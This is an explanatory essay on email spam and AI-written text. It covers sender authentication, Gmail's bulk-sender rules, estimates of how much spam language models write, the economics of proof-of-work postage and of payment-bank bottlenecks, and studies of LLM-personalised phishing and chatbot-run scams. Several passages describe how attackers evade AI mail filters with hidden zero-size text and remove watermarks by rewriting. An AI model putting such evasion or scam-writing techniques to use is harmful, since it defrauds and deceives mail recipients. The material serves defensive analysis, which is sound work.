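1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework)** lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. The owner publishes the list in the internet's directory of names. For example, `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/28 -all` permits 16 addresses and no others. The receiving server looks up the domain in the return address, which most readers never see, and checks whether the sending machine is on its list.
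2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail)** adds a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key from the domain's directory entry. A valid signature shows that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts.
3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance)** compares the results with the "From" address that readers do see. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeded for that same domain. The domain's owner can ask receiving servers to reject failures, treat them as suspicious or simply deliver them.

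A fraudster who owns mailshot.example sends a message that appears to come from accounts@bank.example. A spammer who registered quickcatering.example yesterday sends a sales pitch from sales@quickcatering.example. Both have set up SPF and DKIM correctly for their own domains.

| Check | Forged bank message | Catering pitch |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Passes for mailshot.example | Passes for quickcatering.example |
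| DKIM | Passes for mailshot.example | Passes for quickcatering.example |
| DMARC | Fails, because the reader sees bank.example | Passes, because the reader sees quickcatering.example |
| Result | Rejected, if the bank's record asks for that | Goes on to the content filter |

SPF and DKIM are not enough by themselves, because the forged message passes both checks for a domain that the reader never sees. The catering pitch passes every check because its sender is truthful about the domain. Authentication also can't stop the fraudster from registering a name that resembles the bank's.

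Sender authentication helps against spam mainly indirectly, by letting providers judge a domain by its record. If senders can forge any domain name, the name's owner gets the bad reputation. Once a provider can trust the name, it can hold earlier complaints against the right domain. A spammer can still switch to a new domain, but that domain has no good reputation yet, so a provider can treat its first messages with caution.

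Many domains get less protection than this because their owners set up the checks badly or not at all. Czybik and colleagues scanned more than 12 million domains in 2023 and found SPF records for 56.5%. 34.7% of domains allowed more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail, often because the owner had approved every address belonging to a large hosting company. A spammer who rents a machine from that company may be able to send mail that passes SPF for somebody else's domain. The researchers emailed nearly 112,000 operators about their errors, but only 3.3% of the faulty records had been fixed two weeks later.

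Persuasion alone evidently spreads email authentication slowly. In *The Coverage Gap*, Mellafe (2026) found it misconfigured at 766 of the 915 organisations that Chile's government classes as vital, such as hospitals and banks. According to Mellafe, earlier research suggests that a binding requirement on a defined group best predicts rapid adoption. In 2024 the largest mailbox providers imposed such a requirement on bulk senders.

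### Gmail's and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo announced their requirements for bulk senders in October 2023 and began applying them in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all mail from the same main domain together, and a sender that meets the definition once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Yahoo doesn't set a number. According to the email delivery company Mailgun, Marcel Becker, who manages Yahoo's mail products, thinks any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

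Google requires bulk senders to:

- use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and send from an address that matches at least one of the two checks
- let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click, and act on the request within 48 hours
- keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%

A sender of 5,000 messages a day reaches the 0.3% limit at 15 complaints. This limit is the closest email has come to enforcing a rule on volume and consent together. It resembles Postel's 1975 proposal, in which a host would count only unwanted messages. Google can apply the limit without deciding whether a message is commercial or whether a machine wrote it.

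Google tightened enforcement in November 2025 and now temporarily or permanently rejects some mail that fails its requirements. Failed authentication can get a message rejected, while a sender who omits the unsubscribe link or has a complaint rate above 0.3% instead loses Google's help with delivery problems. Complaint rates of 0.1% or higher also make later messages more likely to land in the spam folder.

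The hospice that emails 20,000 past donors would probably fall under these rules. If a third of the donors use Gmail, a single winter appeal would send them about 6,700 messages and permanently make the hospice a bulk sender. It would then need to keep complaints below 20 for that mailing. This is reasonable because most of its readers know the hospice, though its volunteers may need help with DKIM.

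The 5,000 people who each send 40 AI-written pitches a day are individually far below Google's threshold for bulk senders. They would exceed it only if their sales tool sent everything from one main domain, because Google would then count up to 200,000 messages a day together. If each person uses a separate domain or an ordinary webmail account, none of them counts as a bulk sender. Google can still filter their mail, but it can't use the bulk rules to make them offer an unsubscribe link.

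### Fewer unauthenticated messages, but how much less spam?

In October 2024 Google reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. It put the total reduction for 2024 at 265 billion messages and said 50% more bulk senders were following good security practice. Tech360.tv attributed the figures to Kumaran, who was about to present them at an industry conference. Valimail, which sells email authentication, repeats them in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* as proof that the rules had a huge effect.

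Google's figures are good evidence that senders changed how they set up their mail, but they don't show how much less spam people received. Suppose a provider handles 100 messages a day, 60 wanted and 40 spam, and 10 of each are unauthenticated. After a new rule, senders set up authentication for 8 of those 10 wanted messages and 5 of those 10 spam messages. Unauthenticated mail falls from 20 messages to 7, a drop of 65%, but the provider still receives 40 spam messages.

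The size of the reduction also roughly limits the possible benefit. A drop of 265 billion messages by early October is about a billion a day, while Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day in 2023. Even if all the missing messages had been spam and none came back with authentication, the drop would equal only about 7% of what Gmail was already blocking.

The rules may still have helped Gmail catch more of the rest. An earlier requirement, introduced in 2022, had cut unauthenticated mail by 75%, and Kumaran wrote that Google could then block malicious messages "with higher precision". That is plausible, because reputations are more reliable when fewer senders can send mail under someone else's name. Google's published results don't compare how much spam reached inboxes before and after, which would test this directly.

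### How much spam is AI-written?

The best estimate comes from Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. They worked with the security company Barracuda to analyze hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails that its filters caught between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody knows for certain which of those emails a model wrote, so the researchers assumed that people wrote nearly all email before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They could then measure a detector's false-positive rate by how often it flagged messages from before that date, since each flag was almost certainly a mistake. They also tested three detection methods on emails they had generated with AI.

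Suppose a detector flags 2% of old, human-written emails, 92% of known AI emails and 47% of this month's emails. The share of this month's emails that is AI-written is then (47 − 2) / (92 − 2), or 50%. Such calibration can give the AI-written share of a large collection even when the detector is too unreliable to judge any one message.

Hao and colleagues used the most precise of their three methods to estimate that models wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025. For business email fraud, in which a criminal typically impersonates a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment, the figure was at least 14%. These are lower bounds because the researchers chose their method to avoid false alarms. The figures are 20 months old, so the shares are probably higher now.

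Spammers seemed to use models mainly to polish their writing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording got past filters or attracted more clicks. According to the lead author in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), polishing made spam harder to detect.

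Barracuda's data don't show whether AI-written spam escapes filters more often than other spam, because Barracuda had caught every message in them. They do show that AI writing alone often wasn't enough to get a message past a commercial filter. If AI-written spam does escape more often, its share of all spam is higher than the 51% found among caught messages, and its share of the spam people see is higher still. Barracuda's headline is misleading because the study covered only spam that had been caught, not what reached inboxes.

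### High test scores and the spam that gets through

Commercial filters score extremely well in tests. In September 2026, Răileanu and Luca published results for ten full email security products and one open-source filter. Bitdefender's product caught 99.994% of spam and 99.970% of phishing, with a false-positive rate of 0.00%. Nine of the ten full products won an award. The published results probably make the field look stronger than it is, because the results for about half of the products tested were kept private.

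At those rates, Bitdefender would miss 60 of every million spam messages and 300 of every million phishing messages. The testers also described three phishing emails that were hard to block, and the senders of two had authenticated them correctly:

- A message in German claimed to be about an unpaid invoice. The sender used Amazon's email service and a properly signed domain. The link led to a page that examined the visitor's browser before sending them on to a cryptocurrency site, so an automated scanner could easily see only harmless content.
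- A message in Romanian impersonated a bank and threatened to restrict the recipient's account. It came from a properly signed domain that had nothing to do with the bank. The sender had also written the link's numerical address in an unusual notation that some filters can't read.

A bank's DMARC record does not protect against the second message, because the sender never claimed the bank's domain and used the bank's name only in the text.

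The test may also be a poor guide to how well filters catch personalised AI pitches. Its spam comes from outside suppliers, including Project Honey Pot, which collects mail sent to trap addresses. A tool that looks up a person's employer and job before writing will rarely choose an address that belongs to nobody. A filter could therefore score 99.99% on trap mail and still let through most of what Kafasis and Heer complained about.

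Other recent reports show filter failures that an average hides. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company. Each email came from a different real mailbox, asked about a different property and used different words. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting through a genuine Google link that redirected to another site. Nobody had received mail from these senders before, so their reputations didn't help. The account comes from Proofpoint, which sells filters that look for a message's purpose. That approach could link the conversations, but only after the attacker had made the request.

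Some attackers get past newer filters with an old trick. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that the only two ways past a Bayesian filter were to add innocent words or use fewer guilty ones. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, reports that Barracuda had counted more than a million phishing emails since April that hid innocent words from the reader, for instance in zero-size type. Older filters looked for hidden text, but many AI filters processed all the text in a message alike, so they counted the hidden words as part of it. This flaw can be fixed, and it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the email.

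*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of filters on human and AI text, testing ten phishing detectors on both. Nine of the ten scored lower on the AI-written collections. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, SecureNet, the best on human-written text, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. But the human and AI collections also differed in other ways, so machine authorship may not explain the whole drop. The researchers also didn't retrain the detectors on newer mail, whereas a commercial provider updates its filters constantly.

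Chen and colleagues found one likely cause that retraining may not fix. In human-written mail, phishing contained noticeably more persuasive language than ordinary messages. Models added persuasive language to both kinds of mail, often more to the ordinary messages. A filter that looks for persuasive language will therefore find it in more wanted mail as people use chatbots for everyday correspondence.

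### Detecting AI text is a different job

Even a perfect AI detector would make a poor spam filter. Suppose that 450,000 of a million messages are spam, and that models wrote 51% of the spam and helped draft a fifth of the wanted mail. Blocking every message a model wrote or helped draft would stop 229,500 spam messages, but it would let through the other 220,500 and block 110,000 wanted messages.

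Real detectors also make mistakes. According to the security company LevelBlue, many look for predictable word choices and for sentences of similar length and structure. People who write plainly, or in a second language, can produce text with the same features. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It withdrew the tool six months later.

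Newer commercial detectors are much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three with an open-source detector. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. Their results predate today's models, and more recent independent error rates for email are hard to find. Sublime Security, which makes email filters, quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as models write more like people.

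A detector with a 0.5% false-positive rate would still wrongly flag 5,000 of every million messages that people wrote themselves. That may be tolerable if flagged messages only go through another filter, but it is too high for closing accounts or deleting mail. Anyone who plans to use a detector should first run it on their own organisation's email from before November 2022, as Hao and colleagues did, and count the messages it flags.

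Watermarks make AI text easier to recognise. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the possible next words are "green" and which half are "red". The model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green words.

About half the words in unmarked text should be green, or about 100 in a 200-word text, and chance will rarely move that count by more than 15. If a watermark raises the count to 140, coincidence is practically ruled out. In a 20-word message, the same watermark would produce 14 green words instead of 10, and about 6% of unmarked messages would reach 14 by chance. Short pitches, reviews and comments are therefore the hardest to check.

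Rewriting also weakens the mark. If another program replaces half the words in the 200-word text, the expected count falls to about 120, which roughly 3 in 1,000 unmarked texts would also reach. A spammer can also avoid watermarks by running an open-weight model without one. Google has used a related method to watermark text from its Gemini app since 2024. However, a mail provider can check for a mark only if the AI company shares its key or offers a checking service. The labelling duties now in force in the EU don't remove these limits.

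A watermark may be more useful after someone has reported a message as spam. It can show which company's model probably generated the text, and that company can search its records for the account that requested it. A mistake at that stage wastes an investigator's time but doesn't cause anyone to lose mail.

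## Raising the sender's costs and cutting off the income

Filters don't have to stop every message to put a spammer out of business. They only have to stop enough that the rest no longer pay. Other measures can have the same effect by raising the cost of sending or by blocking the money that comes back. A formula for the sender's profit makes them comparable:

profit = N × c × m − N × s − F

The sender breaks even when the cost of sending one message, s, equals c × m − F/N, where c is the conversion rate, m is the sender's income per sale, F is the fixed cost of the campaign, such as a website, and N is the number of messages.

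### The accounts of one campaign

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured most of these terms for drug advertisements sent by the Storm botnet. The researchers ran eight of the infected computers that relayed Storm's instructions, and replaced the links in the advertisements with links to their own copy of the pharmacy's website. Visitors could fill a basket there, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, so the 28 "sales" were attempted purchases, some of which might have failed at a real shop.

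| Stage, 21 March to 15 April 2008 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | |
| Accepted by a mail server | About 82,700,000 | 24% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 baskets totaled $2,731.88, and all but one contained male-enhancement products. Pharmacies typically paid spammers a 40–50% commission. At 50%, the spammer would have earned $1,366, which would cover a sending cost of $3.93 per million messages but leave nothing for fixed costs.

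Kanich and colleagues cite a market price of just under $80 per million emails. At that price, the campaign would have cost about 20 times what it earned. They suspected that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves and so paid only to run the botnet. At the Cutwail botnet's later price of about $3.33 per million, a customer with Storm's sales would have made a small profit on a 50% commission and a small loss on a 40% commission.

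The next table changes one term at a time.

| Change to the campaign | Highest affordable cost per million messages |
|---|---|
| None | $3.93 |
| The commission is 40% | $3.14 |
| Better filters halve the number of purchases | $1.96 |
| The sender has $1,000 of fixed costs | $1.05 |
| The shop fails to collect payment on nine orders in ten | $0.39 |
| Three times as many visitors buy | $11.79 |

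Only the effect of fixed costs depends on the number of messages. If the campaign were ten times as large, $1,000 of fixed costs would lower the affordable price by 29 cents instead of $2.88. Spammers can therefore offset a fixed cost by sending more messages, which makes things worse for everyone else.

These figures are better evidence of how the terms interact than of what spammers earn. Chance could have produced anything from about 19 to 40 purchases, and Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. They handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic and scaled up from it to estimate that the pharmacy took in about $7,000 a day and would have taken in $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending.

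### Charging for each message

A charge of a tenth of a cent per message comes to $1,000 per million messages, about 250 times what the pharmacy campaign could afford. Someone who sends 20 emails a day would pay 2 cents a day.

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle instead of charging the sender money. They thought that paying the price of a stamp for a note to a friend would discourage people from using email. The puzzle had to take noticeable effort to solve and almost none to check, and solving many at once could not reduce the effort per puzzle.

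Their simplest version works as follows:

1. The sender's mail program turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number x.
2. It looks for a number y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by a fixed prime number p. If p is 23 and x is 13, then y can be 6, because 36 = 23 + 13.
3. It sends y along with the message.
4. The recipient's program squares y and checks the remainder. If the answer is wrong or the time is too old, it discards the message.

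With a prime of about 300 digits, checking a solution takes one multiplication and finding it takes roughly a thousand. Because x depends on the recipient, a spammer must solve a new puzzle for every address.

Dwork and Naor also saw that the puzzles would stop bulk mail that people wanted. Two of their other puzzles had a secret shortcut. An authority could charge approved bulk senders a fee to use the shortcut on their behalf, and the fee could go to the recipients. People could also list friends and mailing lists whose messages needed no puzzle. The hospice with 20,000 past donors would have had to pay the fee or persuade each donor to list it.

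Adam Back's Hashcash (1997) needed no central authority. The sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, then scrambles the line with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of ones and zeros. The computer keeps changing the number until the result starts with enough zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million.

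The idea reached a wider public in January 2004, when Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, predicted at the World Economic Forum that spam would be "solved" within two years. *Jousting at Spam Windmills* (Gunderloy, 2004) reports that Microsoft was working on three remedies: puzzles that only a person could solve, computations that take a lot of processing time, and a way for recipients to bill senders. Microsoft researchers had been studying "postage" since 2001 in a project called Penny Black, but InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast* reports that the project hadn't attracted the interest Gates may have expected. Five years after the prediction, *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (Prince, 2009) described spam as still a nuisance to companies and consumers.

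### Why the puzzles failed

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They first assumed that spammers bought their own computers. Each machine cost about $1 a day to run, and its owner might want another $1 as pay. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per message, so 2,000 messages could bring in that $2. To keep each machine below 2,000 messages a day, every puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

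They then assumed that spammers used a million hijacked computers. Spammers don't pay for these machines or their electricity, so the puzzles limit them only by taking time. To keep spam down to 1% of legitimate mail, each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes, which would limit each machine to at most 250 messages a day.

Both limits would have held up some honest senders, even though the average honest computer sent only about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that 1.56% sent more than four times the average. The puzzles would delay more people than that, because many users switch on their computers shortly before sending mail, while a hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night. Measured by the hour, the looser limit would have held up 5% of customers and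 the stricter one 13%.

Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID. The same article describes a fix by the researchers Camp and Liu, who combined puzzles with senders' reputations. Most computers never send mail directly, and one that suddenly starts has a 95% chance of sending spam, so it makes sense to demand more work from new senders. But a mail provider that knows this much about a sender can already filter or delay its messages, so the puzzle adds little.

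Charging money avoids the problem of slow computers, but a spammer who hijacks an account would still spend its owner's money. It also works badly against AI sales tools. At a tenth of a cent per message, a caterer who sends 40 pitches a day in the hope of a $2,000 contract would pay 4 cents a day and hardly notice. At 10 cents per message, the caterer would pay $4 a day, but the hospice would pay $2,000 for its winter appeal.

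A deposit that the recipient can claim or leave would separate these two senders better. If one donor in a thousand claimed the 10 cents, the appeal would cost the hospice $2, while the caterer would lose most of the $4 every day. But people could claim every deposit, or sign up for newsletters just to collect them. A mail company could test deposits on a small scale before making them compulsory.

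### The banks behind the shops

A spammer who sells something also has to collect the money. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced these payments by buying from shops advertised in spam. One order began with a Viagra advertisement that the Grum botnet delivered in October 2010. The shop's domain was registered in Russia, its website was hosted in Brazil, and its payment page was in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the parcel arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

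A shop advertised by spam needed a bank to receive its card payments, which a network such as Visa passed on from the customer's bank. Researchers placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, using Visa cards from an issuer that let them see where the payments went. Only 13 banks received the money from the 76 purchases for which they had payment data. Three of those banks handled more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each shop.

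| What the shop needs | How concentrated the supply was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 in bulk, from any of about 900 registrars |
| Web server | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% of the servers | From $30 a month, from thousands of companies |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks of checks, with money held back as security |

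Bank accounts were therefore a bottleneck, a resource that many abusers need, that few suppliers offer and that is slow to replace. Few banks wanted these customers because the seller's bank has to refund buyers if the seller disappears, and card networks can fine the bank for breaking their rules. The researchers kept placing orders for four more months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the study.

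Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could persuade the sellers' banks to act, partly because the sales might be legal where those banks were. They proposed instead that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of online payment to banks known to serve spammers. Investigators could identify a seller's new bank with a few test purchases, faster than the seller could open another account. American issuers had already blocked some payments for online gambling.

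### What happened when accounts closed

The pressure came through the card networks instead. Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies in June 2011, and owners of well-known brands began to complain about individual sellers. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe the procedure:

1. An investigator buys a counterfeit product from the shop.
2. The card record shows which bank received the money.
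3. The brand's owner complains to the card network, which tells the bank to act or face fines.
4. The bank closes the seller's account and may keep the money it was holding.

That last loss could be large, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and in many cases the sum exceeded $1 million.

McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders over two years with 40 sales programmes, the businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers commissions. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. Accounts nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table compares what happened after sellers stopped using accounts that had drawn a complaint and accounts that had not.

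| What the seller did next | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Took payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Took payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Completed no further purchase by the researchers | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks but did much less to stop them from taking payments altogether, since 18% of the accounts without a complaint also had no successor. The last row may overstate how many sellers closed, because some had learned to recognise the researchers and refuse their orders.

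The evidence is stronger for counterfeit software. From November 2011, one large software maker complained about every seller it could find and then about each new account they opened. One programme, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later reported that all the software programmes had closed. A Latvian bank that handled some of their payments also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints may not be the only cause of the closures.

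Pharmacies held out better. Their trade was bigger and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Even so, one affiliate wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm."

### How sellers screened their customers

Sellers realised that the complaints began with test purchases, so they tried to identify the buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers before accepting an order. Others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription, rejected cards from particular banks, or served only existing customers. Repeat orders made up about 30% of sales at one large pharmacy, so a seller that turned away new customers gave up most of its business.

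Screening made investigations slower and more expensive, but it also drove away real customers. After one programme started asking for photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. If that happened to the Storm campaign, it could afford to spend only 39 cents per million messages on sending.

Sellers had other ways to protect their accounts too:

- Two software programmes stopped selling the products of the company that was complaining. They went on selling other companies' software, but the complainant no longer had grounds to object.
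- Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions, which customers were less likely to recognise.
- Many pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. In 2010 about 10% of pharmacy payments had the wrong category. By the last two months of the study, the figure was close to 70%.
- One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

A few sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. Customers who wanted cheap software had little reason to learn a new way to pay.

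Visa's new rules may also have contributed to the decline in spam from June 2012 that Edwards and colleagues found.

Payment companies have tried the same approach on other trades. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers tracked 60 services that flood websites with traffic for a fee and reported their accounts to PayPal, which investigated and restricted the accounts. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a study of people who sell sexual images while posing as the person in them, cites research in which sellers of traffic attacks switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed their accounts, but earned less than before. The study also found that image sellers still used PayPal heavily despite the company's efforts, and advised each other to take Amazon gift cards.

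A payment company needs grounds for closing an account. Counterfeit goods gave brand owners a legal complaint, but a catering company that sends thousands of AI-written pitches is selling a lawful service, and no bank will close its account just because the pitches are annoying. The company that makes the sales tool is a more promising target because it collects subscriptions from all the tool's users, but a payment company would still need to find that the tool breaks a law or one of the payment company's own rules.

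### Language models and the cost of a click

Personalised messages cost more to write, so a sender needs a reason to expect a higher return from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* gives the best measurements. The researchers sent imitation scam emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. For the personalised emails, a program searched the web for each person's address and gave the first five results to open-weight models, which wrote a profile of the person and then an email based on it.

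| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks as a share of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The nearly threefold advantage over generic emails is probably an overestimate. Everyone who got a personalised email had public information about them online, but most people in the generic groups did not. In smaller comparison groups of people who also had public information, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, averaging about 6%. Compared with that average, personalisation adds about 4 clicks per 100 emails instead of 6.

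Other features of the experiment make the click rates hard to apply elsewhere. The university let the emails past its spam filter, which would raise the click rates, and warned staff that a test was coming, which would lower them. The experiment also measured clicks, not losses.

The automated emails cost just under 3 cents each, including web searches and the rental of a graphics processor, so each extra click cost between 50 and 75 cents. Storm's spammer would have earned only 13 cents per visit to the pharmacy, so personalisation would have lost money. If the cost per email fell to a third of a cent, an extra click would cost 6 to 8 cents, and personalised drug advertising could be profitable. A fraudster who hopes to get into a company's network can already afford much more than 75 cents per click.

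Each email took about 45 seconds of computing to write, slightly longer than the 43-second puzzle in Laurie and Clayton's first calculation, and the machine was much more expensive. Senders with enough computing power to write messages this way could also solve a puzzle for each one.

The researcher's own emails got more than twice as many clicks as the model's but took seven minutes each to write. At $20 an hour, they cost $2.33 per email and nearly $10 per click, compared with about 30 cents per click for the model. Writing by hand still makes sense for a few valuable targets, but the model is far cheaper for reaching thousands of ordinary ones.

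### The cost of answering replies

Many frauds need a conversation before anyone pays, which adds another cost to the formula:

profit = N × c × m − N × r × h − N × s − F

Here r is the share of recipients who reply and h is the cost of dealing with one reply. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this cost to explain why scammers keep telling a story most people know, that of the Nigerian prince with a fortune to move abroad. He argued that the story saves the scammer work, because sceptical people ignore the email and most of those who answer are gullible enough to pay.

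Suppose a scammer can send either an absurd email or a plausible one, and each victim pays $1,000 (an invented figure). The scammer's choice depends on who answers the replies.

| First email | Replies | Victims | Profit if staff answer at $20 per reply | Profit if a chatbot answers at 10 cents per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 60 | 8 | $6,800 | $7,994 |
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $9,900 |

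An absurd email earns a scammer more when staff have to answer the replies, but a chatbot can talk to a thousand people to find ten victims, which makes a plausible email more profitable. If Herley is right, language models should make scam emails more believable even when the scammers could already have written believable ones. They also weaken a defence that follows from Herley's argument, which is to waste scammers' time with false replies.

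This depends on whether a chatbot can persuade people as well as a human scammer. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested this in week-long conversations. The model got 46% of participants to comply with a request, compared with 18% for human operators. The test was small and the request harmless, so it doesn't show that a model could persuade people to hand over their savings. The romance scammers in Cambodia still relied on human staff after the opening conversation.

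### AI text that depends on a payment company

AI-written websites funded by advertising have a clear bottleneck: the owner depends on an advertising company to sell the space and on search engines or social media to send visitors. The sites need very few visits to cover the cost of writing. Suppose a page costs a tenth of a cent to write and advertisers pay $5 per thousand visits. A single visit then brings in half a cent, enough to pay for five pages.

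Advertising on AI-written sites is highly concentrated. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, found 393 advertisements from major brands on such sites, and Google had placed more than 90% of them. Google normally pays a site's owner the following month, so it can withhold the money if it finds a violation in time. But it also earns a share of every advertisement, which gives it mixed motives, like an internet provider with a spammer for a customer. By May 2025 NewsGuard had counted 1,271 AI-written news sites with little human oversight, up from 49 two years earlier. The count doesn't show how many make money, but it provides no evidence that losing advertising has driven them out.

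Search engines may have done more to cut off income by sending fewer visitors to AI-written pages, since a page that nobody visits earns nothing. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that models wrote about half of new articles on the web but only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's results. Its estimates depend on an AI detector, and AI-written articles may rank less often because readers prefer other pages.

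Self-published books have an even narrower bottleneck because so many of their authors rely on Amazon, which lists the book, takes the payment and pays the author a royalty about two months later. In September 2023 Amazon limited authors to three new titles a day, which still allows one account to publish more than a thousand books a year. That month it also began requiring authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company, though not to readers. Originality.ai, which sells AI detection, examined 558 herbal remedy books that appeared on Amazon between January and September 2025 and judged 82% of them likely to be AI-written.

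Amazon waits two months before it pays royalties. It could hold a new author's royalties for longer, as banks did with risky sellers, and keep them if many buyers asked for refunds. This would hurt the publisher of a thousand worthless books more than an honest author who used a chatbot to tidy up a manuscript. It would also delay every honest beginner's income, so Amazon would need to release the money once a book had a reasonable record.

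### AI text that doesn't

A sponsor pays for propaganda in advance and may be satisfied with very few readers, so there are no customers to cut off. In December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Moscow organisation that it accused of running AI-written fake news sites for Russian military intelligence. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that the network, which it calls CopyCop, had added more than 300 websites that year and was writing its articles with modified versions of Meta's Llama models on its own machines. Sanctions may have made it harder to pay for servers and staff, but they evidently didn't stop the work. Firms that sell influence campaigns to private clients are more vulnerable to financial pressure because they need to be paid, but investigators first have to identify the clients.

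Fraudsters who take payment in cryptocurrency avoid card networks, and often they don't need a shop either. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) contrasts ordinary spammers, who must maintain credible websites and find willing banks, with people who threaten to reveal embarrassing videos, which usually don't exist, unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin. These senders needed no product, delivery or refunds, and the paper estimates that one such operation took at least $1.3 million in 11 months.

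More recent figures suggest that scams using AI tools take in more money. In January 2026 Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reported that scams whose operators paid sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Larger operations can more easily afford such tools, so the difference doesn't show that the tools caused the extra income.

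Scammers still have to turn cryptocurrency into money they can spend, and some of the services they use are concentrated. In May 2025 Telegram closed the channels of Haowang Guarantee, a huge marketplace that sold money laundering and other services to scammers. Within weeks, much of the trade moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee. Opening a new channel is much quicker than satisfying a bank's checks, and no card network was withholding the marketplace's money.

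Victims face an obstacle too, since many have never bought cryptocurrency. That obstacle was enough to defeat the software sellers in 2012, because their customers could shop elsewhere. But a romance scammer can spend weeks coaching a victim through the purchase, and a chatbot makes that coaching less work. The victim's own bank may be the last company able to stop the payment, by delaying a large first transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange and asking what it is for.

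## Protecting places that must read what they are sent

The operator of a mail server can refuse a message without any obligation to the sender, but an American agency that proposes a regulation must invite public comments and respond to the important ones in its final rule. Other institutions have practical reasons to read what strangers send. A bug report may describe a security flaw that criminals could use, and a magazine that ignores unknown writers will not find new ones. These readers can't filter as freely as Gmail does, because if they wrongly reject a message they may lose evidence, a chance to fix a flaw, or a new author.

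### Comments on proposed regulations

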